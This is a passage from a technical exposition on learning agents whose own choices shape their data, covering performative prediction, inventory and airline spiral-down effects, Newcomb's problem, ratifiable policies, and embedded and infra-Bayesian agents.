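The agents start with arbitrary Q-values (the reward each expects over time from each action in each situation), within the range that is possible. In each round, every agent

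1. adopts the policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value in each situation,
2. replaces its model with the exact long-run signal frequencies that everyone's current policies produce, and
3. updates its Q-values once, using the new model.

These agents use much more data than the seller that trusts the last price, because step 2 assumes unlimited data from each set of policies. But they plan more gradually, since a single update doesn't fully solve the planning problem.

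To show that small errors in a model do limited damage, Hamed and colleagues compare the Q-values from two models of the signal. Suppose the models' probabilities for each of $|S|$ signals never differ by more than $\varepsilon_\mu$, no payoff exceeds $G$ in size, and the discount factor is $\delta$. In the long run the Q-values then differ by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_\mu\,|S|\,G}{(1-\delta)^2}.$$

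One factor of $1/(1-\delta)$ appears because a wrong signal probability affects the expected value of the whole future, and the other because the agent repeats the error in every later period. With two signals, payoffs up to 100 and $\delta = 0.7$, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities can change a Q-value by up to 22. At $\delta = 0.9$, the change can be as large as 200.

Coupling affects the size of $\varepsilon_\mu$. A change of policies shifts the signal frequencies by at most a multiple of $\lambda$. The multiple depends on how sensitive the system's long-run distribution is to small changes, and on the probability of the rarest combination of an agent's memory and state. When a combination is rare, a small shift in probability can greatly change the signal frequencies within it.

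The theorem for agents that always take the highest-valued action assumes that an empirical-evidence equilibrium exists, in which policies are optimal and models match the frequencies those policies produce. It also assumes that in every situation the equilibrium action's value exceeds the next best by a margin $\xi > 0$. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the Q-values eventually come within $\xi/2$ of their equilibrium values and stay there. No other action can then have the highest Q-value, so every agent plays its equilibrium policy. The models become exactly right, and the remaining error in the Q-values shrinks by a factor of $\delta$ each round.

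How small the coupling must be depends on the margin, and the theorem doesn't establish when an equilibrium with a margin exists. The theorem also rules out a second equilibrium at such low coupling, because the loop converges to the same one from every starting point. With strong coupling there can be several, as the example of the seller with two strict equilibria shows.

Hamed and colleagues need neither assumption if the agents choose by a softmax rule, which takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At $\tau = 1$, an agent picks the better of two actions 56% of the time if their Q-values differ by 0.25, and almost always if they differ by 10. A small change in Q-values causes only a small change in the policy, so for small enough $\lambda$, each round brings any two sets of Q-values closer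 together by at least a fixed factor. The loop therefore converges to the same point wherever it starts. This point is only an approximate equilibrium, because the agents sometimes take worse actions. The coupling has to be weaker as the rule gets closer to always picking the best action.

The thresholds from the proofs are very conservative. In the two-agent example below, the softmax guarantee at $\tau = 1$ would require $\lambda$ to be below $10^{-6}$ if the sensitivity constant were 1. The coupling through the agents' own states alone is about 1.5, measured against the example's baseline.

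### The two-agent example

Hamed and colleagues ran the loop on the example from the first section, which has four environment states and two signals for each agent. Its transition probabilities put weight $\alpha$ on a part that depends on actions and $1 - \alpha$ on a part that doesn't. Under both the highest-value rule and the softmax rule, the loop converged at $\alpha = 0.9$, but the second agent's policy cycled at $\alpha = 1$.

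The payoffs help to explain this. The first agent earns more from its second action whichever signal appears, so it never has a reason to change. The second agent earns:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 31 | −100 |
| Action 2 | −21 | −37 |

The second agent's payoffs don't depend on its own state, so its choice depends on how likely signal 1 is. Action 1 is better if that probability is above about 0.548. At the equilibrium for $\alpha = 0.9$, the agent's model gives signal 1 a probability of 0.64 after signal 1 and 0.55 after signal 2. The agent therefore always takes action 1, but after signal 2 the two actions are almost equally good.

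At $\alpha = 1$ the tie breaks the other way. If the second agent always takes action 1, the transition probabilities imply that signal 1 follows signal 2 only 53% of the time, so action 2 becomes the better choice after signal 2. Once the agent makes that change, the figure rises to about 58% and action 1 looks better again. As with the seller's two batch sizes, each choice produces data that make the other look better.

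Hamed and colleagues report that the loop commonly converges over a broad range of coupling values, well beyond the range where they can prove convergence. They leave open what happens as the agents' actions come to dominate the environment.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning has a version of this loop. A traffic forecast, for example, changes which roads people take, and so changes the traffic it was meant to forecast. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a general theory of such cases, called performative prediction, in which the distribution of the data depends on the predictor in use. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on the data that the first one produces, so retraining on that data returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower average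 loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

The seller fits this definition if its loss is cost minus revenue, $q^2/2 - pq$. Retraining sets $q$ to the average price. At $b = 1$, the stable output is 6 and the optimal output is 4. If the loss were the squared error of the price forecast, the stable point would also be optimal, because the forecast at 6 is correct on average. The stable and optimal points can therefore differ when an agent acts on its predictions, even though they can coincide when its only goal is to predict well.

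Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the usual condition as $\epsilon < \alpha/\beta$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the data move when the predictor changes, $\alpha$ how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the predictor and the data. For the seller with cost $cq^2/2$, the response is weak enough if $b < c$, as in the price loop.

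In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) examines what happens when the response is strong. In the simplest case, the average outcome is a fixed part plus $\beta$ times the prediction, where $\beta$ is now the feedback strength. The seller's price is such an outcome, with a fixed part of 12 and $\beta = -b$. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts watch time and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. If a video would get 10 minutes without this feedback and $\beta = 0.5$, the stable prediction is $10/(1-0.5) = 20$ minutes. This prediction is correct on average, but it causes half of the watch time itself. If $\beta = 1.2$, retraining from a prediction of 10 minutes gives 22, then 36.4, and the predictions keep rising.

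Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. With a penalty of strength $\delta$ (here not a discount factor), each new prediction is the average outcome divided by $1 + \delta$, and retraining converges if $|\beta|$ is below $1 + \delta$. At $\beta = 1.2$ and $\delta = 1$, the prediction for the video settles at 12.5 minutes. A video with half the merit settles at 6.25, so the predictions keep the right proportions, but they are too low, because the first video actually gets $10 + 1.2 \times 12.5 = 25$ minutes.

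With the penalty, at $b = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the seller's estimates run 12, 0, 6, 3, 4.5 and settle at 4, which is also its best output. It then expects a price of 4 and always gets 8. To produce its best output, the seller must value an extra unit at the price minus $bq$, which at that output equals the price divided by $1 + b$. A penalty of exactly $b$ therefore corrects the seller's decision by making its forecast wrong. A seller would have to know $b$ to choose that penalty, and could then put $b$ in the model instead.

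The seller can also estimate $b$ from how its estimates change during retraining. At $b = 0.5$, the first three estimates were 12, 6 and 9, so they changed by $-6$ and then $+3$, which gives $\beta = 3/(-6) = -0.5$. Hardt uses this ratio to jump straight to the stable point, which for the seller is 8. The seller could do better by using the ratio to find its best output, which is 6. The method only works if the agent suspects that its predictions affect what it observes, and if its surroundings otherwise stay the same. If demand had risen by 1 before the second change, the third estimate would have been 10, and the seller would have calculated $b$ as 0.67. Noise causes similar errors, and a seller whose estimates have already stopped changing has no changes to compare.

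*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist, or may be very hard to compute, if the feedback is strong or the loss lacks the right curvature. The paper instead considers mixtures of models that are stable on average, much as the seller with two batch sizes has a resting point only if it mixes them.

The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates methods that look for stable points from those that look for optimal ones. It warns that plain retraining may not converge, or may converge to a stable point that is suboptimal and possibly unfair. Optimum-seeking methods estimate how the loss changes once the data have responded, which for the seller again means estimating $b$.

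### Sales that the shop itself limits

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent sees every signal its policy produces. If the policy also decides which signals the agent records, re-estimating the model can move the policy steadily in the wrong direction.

Suppose customers ask a shop for 4, 7 and 5 kilograms of flour over three days, and this pattern repeats. The shop stocks the same amount every morning and, after each three-day round, sets the next round's daily amount to its average recorded sales.

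| Round | Daily stock | Recorded sales | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4, 4.67, 4.67 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 4, 4.44, 4.44 | 4.30 |

Each round lowers the shop's stock by a third of the remaining distance to 4, while average demand stays at 5.33. Starting with the correct average doesn't help, because a shop that stocks 5.33 records average sales of 4.78 and keeps lowering its stock from there. Once it stocks 4, it sells 4 every day, so its forecast always matches its sales.

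The shop's error is to treat *sales*, and not just demand, as exogenous. The shop can see evidence of this in the shelf, which is empty every evening. If it recorded when it sold out, it would know that demand on those days was at least as high as sales.

*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes the same decline in exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that gives recent sales more weight. It compares this method with a version that allows for days when stock ran out. Under the standard method, the stock level falls systematically after a shortage and lost sales accumulate, though the paper concedes that no real inventory manager would follow the forecasts so blindly. Even a crude correction can help. If the shop always stocks half a kilogram more than its average sales, it settles at 5.25 kilograms instead of 4.

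Correcting for missing observations is harder when the agent can't tell what they would have been. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study predictors that affect which outcomes are observed, as when a lender sees repayments only on the loans it grants. They show that retraining on the observed outcomes alone can keep the predictor from converging to a stable one. They instead prepare for the worst case within a known range for the missing outcomes, which keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the true stable point.

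### Airlines that stop selling expensive tickets

Airlines can lose money in a similar way even if they record every customer. An airline often sells the same seats at a high and a low fare, and holds back a number of them, called the protection level, for customers who will pay the high fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how wrong assumptions about customers can make high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue fall together over time.

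This happens because some customers would pay the high fare but buy the cheap ticket if they can. Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the fares are 1 and 0.7, and 60 of these flexible customers arrive first, followed by 20 who buy only high-fare tickets. The airline protects as many seats for the high fare as it had high-fare customers on the last flight.

| Flight | Seats protected | Low-fare tickets sold | High-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
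|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 71 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 62 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 62 |

The airline turns nobody away, so no demand is missing from its records. But each time it offers more cheap seats, more of its flexible customers take them, and it concludes that fewer people want expensive ones. After the third flight its forecast of 20 is right every time, even though it would earn 80 by offering no cheap seats.

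A conference paper with the same title by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) gives an example with random demand and the same fares and capacity. On average, 50 customers who want only cheap tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who want only expensive tickets. The airline wrongly believes that 75 want only cheap tickets and 75 want only expensive ones. It uses Littlewood's rule, a standard formula that holds a seat back for the high fare as long as the chance of selling it at that fare is at least the ratio of the low fare to the high one, here 70%.

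With its original beliefs, the airline would protect 70 seats, when the best number is 95. If exactly 50 customers of each kind came, protecting 70 seats would earn 91 and protecting 95 would earn 98.5. In simulations by Kleywegt and colleagues, the airline instead started with 100 protected seats and updated that number from recorded high-fare sales. The number fell towards zero, the worst possible level, which would earn 70 from the same customers, so the airline would have done better not to learn from its data.

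The number of protected seats limits the airline's high-fare sales, just as stock limited the shop's sales. High-fare sales often fall short of that number but seldom exceed it, so the updates lower it. Counting the customers it turned away would help the airline here, because it would learn that about 100 people per flight will pay the high fare when cheap tickets run out early. Counting would not have helped in the simpler example above, where there were no turned-away customers to count.

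Re-estimation works better when the factors the model omits stay constant. Homem-de-Mello, Cooper and Kleywegt (2015) discuss a conjecture that a seller's demand model may capture the effects of competitors even though it doesn't explicitly include them. This is partly true in the market where the price is 12 minus the combined output of two sellers. A seller that knows its own effect on the price but doesn't know it has a rival finds that its prices fit $9 - q$, since the rival's 3 units have lowered the 12 to 9. It then makes 3 units, as it would if it knew about the rival and took the rival's output as given. The equation stays correct only as long as the rival makes 3 units, and a rival that watches this seller may change its output.

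## When the environment responds to the policy and not only to the action

An agent can model its own action and measure that action's effect correctly, but still miss much of its influence on the environment. This happens when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its individual actions.

Suppose the seller with cost $q^2/2$ has to show a broker its production rule before each period. The broker works out the average output $\bar q$ that the rule implies and sets most of the price from that, so

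$$p = 12 - 0.2q - 0.8\bar q + \varepsilon.$$

If the seller makes the same amount every period, the price averages $12 - q$ as before, so its best output is still 4, which earns 24. To measure its influence on the price, the seller varies its output at random around its usual level and finds that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.2, which is correct under its current rule. It then fits $m - 0.2q$ to its records, and its output settles at 5.45, where it earns 20.8. It would have earned 18 if it had ignored its influence, so the experiment recovers less than half of the 6 it would have lost.

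The seller's model is $P(s \mid a)$, but the true process is $P(s \mid a, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the policy. Random changes in $a$ under one policy can't show what would happen under another.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that, during a trial, chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same every day, and the trial may well favour careful driving. But if a company puts many careful cars on the road, people learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

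### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Beforehand, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

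Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and an agent faces the problem many times. Each time, the predictor examines the agent's policy without looking at the agent's past choices. The agent treats the contents of the opaque box as exogenous and estimates how often the box is full.

| What the agent always does | How often the opaque box is full | Average winnings | What it expects from the other choice |
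|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | 1% | \$11,000 | \$10,000 |
| Takes one box | 99% | \$990,000 | \$991,000 |

Both agents have correctly estimated how often the box is full, and their records will keep matching their estimates as long as they keep their habits. The first agent finds the box almost always empty and concludes that leaving the \$1,000 behind would be foolish. The second finds it almost always full and has no reason to think that its habit has anything to do with that.

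But if the agents act on their models, only the first habit is stable. If the opaque box is full with probability $c$, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000c$ dollars, and taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more, whatever $c$ is. The second agent will therefore start taking both boxes, find the opaque one nearly always empty, and re-estimate $c$ at 1%. Its new forecast is accurate, but its average winnings have fallen by \$979,000.

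### Predicting the policy or predicting the act

The agent could try to correct this by estimating a separate frequency for each choice. Whether that works depends on what the predictor tracks.

Suppose the agent takes one box at random 10% of the time and both boxes otherwise. A predictor that reads the policy has access to this probability but not to the outcome of each draw. We assume that if the agent takes one box with probability $p$, this predictor fills the opaque box with probability $0.98p + 0.01$. A predictor that foresees the action is right about each choice 99% of the time.

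| | Predictor reads the policy | Predictor foresees the act |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full when the agent takes one | 10.8% | 99% |
| Opaque box full when the agent takes both | 10.8% | 1% |
| Average from one box | \$108,000 | \$990,000 |
| Average from both | \$109,000 | \$11,000 |

If the predictor foresees the act, the agent's own records show that taking one box pays far more, so an ordinary learner will do that. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version. They consider the other version more realistic for artificial agents, because a program's choices can look random even though anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

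If the predictor reads the policy, taking both boxes earns exactly \$1,000 more than taking one in every experiment the agent runs within its policy. But the policy's average winnings are $11{,}000 + 979{,}000p$ dollars, where $p$ is the probability of one-boxing. The agent has to compare policies to discover that each additional percentage point of one-boxing raises this average by \$9,790.

Neither difficulty arises if the predictor relies on past choices. Taking one box today then makes a full box more likely later, as cooperating with tit-for-tat brings later cooperation, so an agent that cares about later rounds could take one box for ordinary causal reasons.

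### Whether taking the contents as given is an error

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969, mostly about a version that each person faces only once. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two main theories as rules for choosing an action $a$ when $U$ is the payoff:

- Evidential decision theory maximises $E(U \mid A = a)$, the expected payoff given that the agent takes $a$.
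- Causal decision theory maximises $E(U(a))$, the expected payoff if something set the action to $a$ and left alone everything that the action doesn't cause.

The first rule compares \$990,000 with \$11,000 and recommends taking one box. The second uses the same probability $c$ for both choices, because neither can change what is already in the box, and so recommends taking both boxes.

On the causal view, the two-boxer's model contains no mistake. The boxes' contents count as exogenous by the definition in the first section, since the act doesn't affect them. People who take one box leave richer, but only because the predictor had already rewarded them for being the kind of person who takes one.

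Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends this view with the example of an ordinary predictor. With these prizes, evidential decision theory recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal argues that a predictor could reach a useful accuracy with present-day methods by exploiting statistical patterns in people's choices. If it guessed from someone's age and school grades, for instance, giving up the \$1,000 would not change the grades or the guess. Neal hopes that everyone who imagines such a case will agree that taking both boxes is right.

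The smoking lesion problem also supports the causal side. In its usual form, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking does no harm. Because smokers get cancer more often, applying the evidential rule to these frequencies can favor giving up smoking even for someone who enjoys it, though quitting would not remove the lesion. Evidential theorists often reply that a person who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from giving in to it.

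The case for one-boxing is strongest if the agent is choosing a policy. An agent that can choose its policy before the predictor examines it has a causal reason to become a one-boxer, because the policy will affect the prediction. According to policy-based theories, the agent should follow the best policy even after the box is closed. Causal theorists reply that the causal reason no longer applies at that point. In Neal's version, participants have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so that this thinking can't influence the prediction.

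Neal discusses an objection from Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that the decision was in effect made before the prediction, since later reflection only reveals a view the person already had. Neal answers that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. That is true of people in general, but the more often they did so after the examination, the less accurate a predictor relying on their earlier views would be.

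Neal recommends taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that a predictor can be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, the simulation is also conscious, so a person facing the boxes can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they think the two are equally likely and care about what the original receives, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the \$1 million to be put in the box and a 50% chance of giving up \$1,000. Causal decision theory therefore also favours taking one box.

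Sjölander observes that writers on both sides claim their theory gets such cases right without defining good performance. The answer here depends on that definition. If performance means the payoff from an act once the box is closed, taking both boxes always earns \$1,000 more, but if it means average winnings under a policy that the predictor can read, taking one box earns \$979,000 more. A person who faces the boxes once may reasonably care about the first measure. Someone who designs or trains an agent to face them repeatedly should use the second, which makes it an error to treat the 1% as fixed.

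### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate a value for each action when rewards may depend on the agent's policy. Let $q_\sigma(a)$ be the expected reward from action $a$ while the agent's policy is $\sigma$. A policy $\sigma$ is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest $q_\sigma$. An agent that knew its policy and took the environment's response to it as given would then have no reason to act differently.

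They prove that if such a learner's policy converges at all, it converges to a ratifiable one. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. In the long run, the agent takes only actions whose estimated value is highest or nearly so.
2. If its policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values $q_\sigma(a)$ for that policy.

If the policy settled on a worse action, the estimates would eventually show this, and the agent would shift away from it. Q-learning meets the second condition when rewards change smoothly with the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and it adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate.

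In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the policy, taking both boxes has the higher $q_\sigma$ under every policy, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. A value learner that keeps exploring therefore can't settle on taking one box. If the agent stops exploring, a weaker condition applies: only the actions it still takes must be equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition, so an agent can keep doing it and getting the larger payoff as long as it never learns what taking both would pay. Accurate experiments lead the agent away from the better policy here, unlike in earlier sections, where agents did badly because they never experimented.

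Other problems show that ratifiable policies can be the best available, the worst, or something in between:

| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take both boxes | Always take one |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time | The same |
| Coordination with a copy | Always $a$; always $b$; $a$ a third of the time | Always $a$ |
| Rock–paper–scissors against a copy, with costly losses | Each move a third of the time | Any one move every time |

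In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the man's policy and goes to the city where he expects the man to be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, so a man who chooses each city with equal probability averages 5, while one who always chooses the same city gets 0.

In the coordination game, the opponent draws its move from the same policy as the agent. Each receives 2 if both play $a$, 1 if both play $b$, and nothing otherwise. The three ratifiable policies earn 2, 1 and 0.67.

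In the last game, the opponent again samples its move from the agent's policy. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss $-10$. An agent that always plays rock always draws, but this policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent that always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which loses an average of 3 a round, the lowest average of any policy. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, the learners kept moving from one favourite move to the next in ever longer cycles. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that these learners never converge. Converging would be worse for them, since they could only settle on the even mix.

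Some learners can't reach a ratifiable policy even when it is the best. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate never mixes evenly, so it can't settle in Death in Damascus. It may switch cities often enough to spend half its days in each, but Death knows which city it currently favours and nearly always finds it there. In the previous section, switching between the two batch sizes could earn the seller as much as tossing a coin, because the price responded only to what the seller had made. When the environment responds to the policy, the same long-run shares of actions can be worth 5 if the agent mixes evenly, or almost nothing if it switches between favourites.

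Agents that use the softmax rule do better. Bell and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and these agents reliably found that policy if the randomness in their choices decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which such agents almost surely never converge.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the idea of ratification to bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports that critics have argued that such attempts fail, although Simon Huttegger has more recently developed a theory of deliberation that does reconcile the two. Bell and colleagues show only which policies certain learners can end up with, and don't claim that a rational agent should choose a ratifiable policy.

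An agent that assigns values to whole policies avoids the problem. If it takes both boxes for a hundred rounds and then one box for a hundred, its average payoffs will be about \$11,000 and \$990,000. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work showing that learners of this kind find the best of the policies they consider. This is easy with two choices and one situation, but with ten situations there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and the agent would have to try each for long enough to measure its average.

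In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do in other circumstances. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring this ability by testing the agent in a large set of them.

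### Agents that include themselves in the model

If the environment contains a predictor or a copy of the agent, the agent's own choice may be evidence about what it will encounter. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build this into a Bayesian agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

The usual kind of agent, called decoupled, considers hypotheses about the environment. Each hypothesis gives the probability of each signal after each action, so the agent's model includes its actions. The agent revises its beliefs about the environment when it sees a signal, but not when it chooses an action.

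An embedded agent considers hypotheses about a whole "universe", which includes the agent itself. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for the signals, so the agent revises its beliefs after both. If $w(\lambda)$ is its current belief in $\lambda$, it predicts signal $s$ after action $a$ with probability

$$\rho(s \mid a) = \frac{\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a)\,\lambda(s \mid a)}{\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a)}.$$

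A decoupled agent's formula has no $\lambda(a)$. That factor makes universes in which the agent would choose $a$ count for more.

A prisoner's dilemma against a twin shows the difference. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. For illustration, suppose the agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In the friendly one, the agent and its twin each cooperate independently with probability 0.9. In the hostile one, each does so with probability 0.1.

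| | Twin's chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates | Twin's chance if the agent defects | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Embedded agent | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory and cooperates, although its move does not affect its twin's in either universe. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the same kind of agent could follow causal decision theory by updating its beliefs only on signals when it plans. They chose the evidential rule because it allows new forms of cooperation and fits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together.

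Cooperation in this example doesn't last. After one round in which both cooperate, the agent is almost 99% sure that it is in the friendly universe. If it defected now, it would still think its twin 82% likely to cooperate. An agent that planned one round at a time would therefore defect, since it would expect 2.64 from defecting and 1.80 from cooperating. A single act is strong evidence only while the agent is unsure of its own policy. If both players ran the same program and always made the same move, defecting would always predict defection, and the agent would keep cooperating. As with Newcomb's predictor, the result depends on whether the other player's behavior is linked to the agent's policy or to the particular act.

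Meulemans and colleagues argue that the two formalisms differ, although an embedded agent that plans fully uses only $\rho(s \mid a)$. A decoupled agent would behave in the same way if it started with that formula as its only hypothesis about the environment. In the first round of the example, it would be certain that its twin cooperates 82% of the time after one move and 18% after the other. But splitting each universe into an agent and an environment, and keeping only the environments, generally gives a different model. They also argue that using a single hypothesis hides the agent's real uncertainty, which matters if the agent uses that uncertainty to decide what to explore.

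Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an embedded agent's initial beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment, it behaves exactly like a decoupled agent. It can therefore behave differently only if it believes the two are linked. An agent that always follows the same policy can't easily learn about such a link from its own records. They argue that the agent's initial beliefs should include the link, because a world in which agents share parts of their design takes less information to describe than one in which every agent is different.

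Their convergence theorem requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe. This is demanding because that universe contains the agent and all its reasoning. Even then, the agent reaches a subjective equilibrium, like Kalai and Lehrer's, in which its beliefs about moves it never makes can be wrong.

### Infra-Bayesian learners

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can keep a set of possible environments without giving them probabilities. The agent works out how each policy would do in the worst environment for that policy, then picks the policy with the best result. Its hypotheses may also depend on the policy, so it can represent a predictor directly.

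They tested this on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, using a predictor that reads the policy. If the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$ and the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\,] + (1 - p).$$

This rises with $p$ if the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls if $\alpha$ is below it. In simulation, the agent consistently took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

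We can conclude little about learning from this result, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which they acknowledge left it nothing to learn. Any agent that used the formula to calculate each policy's value and chose the highest would have made the same choices. The agent succeeded because it compared policies. The worst-case rule had no effect because there was no uncertainty for it to address.

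That rule did matter in their other tests, in which rewards depended only on the agent's actions and on chance. In one, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine, and in "risky" worlds the arm that usually gave the higher reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent thought only 1% were, its median regret was about 610 and its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with about 10 and 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right initial belief did as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

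When 99% of worlds were safe, caution led the infra-Bayesian agent to a median regret of about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew how rare the risk was. Aryal and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried between rounds, and they haven't yet shown that such an agent can learn from experience that its environment is responding to its policy.
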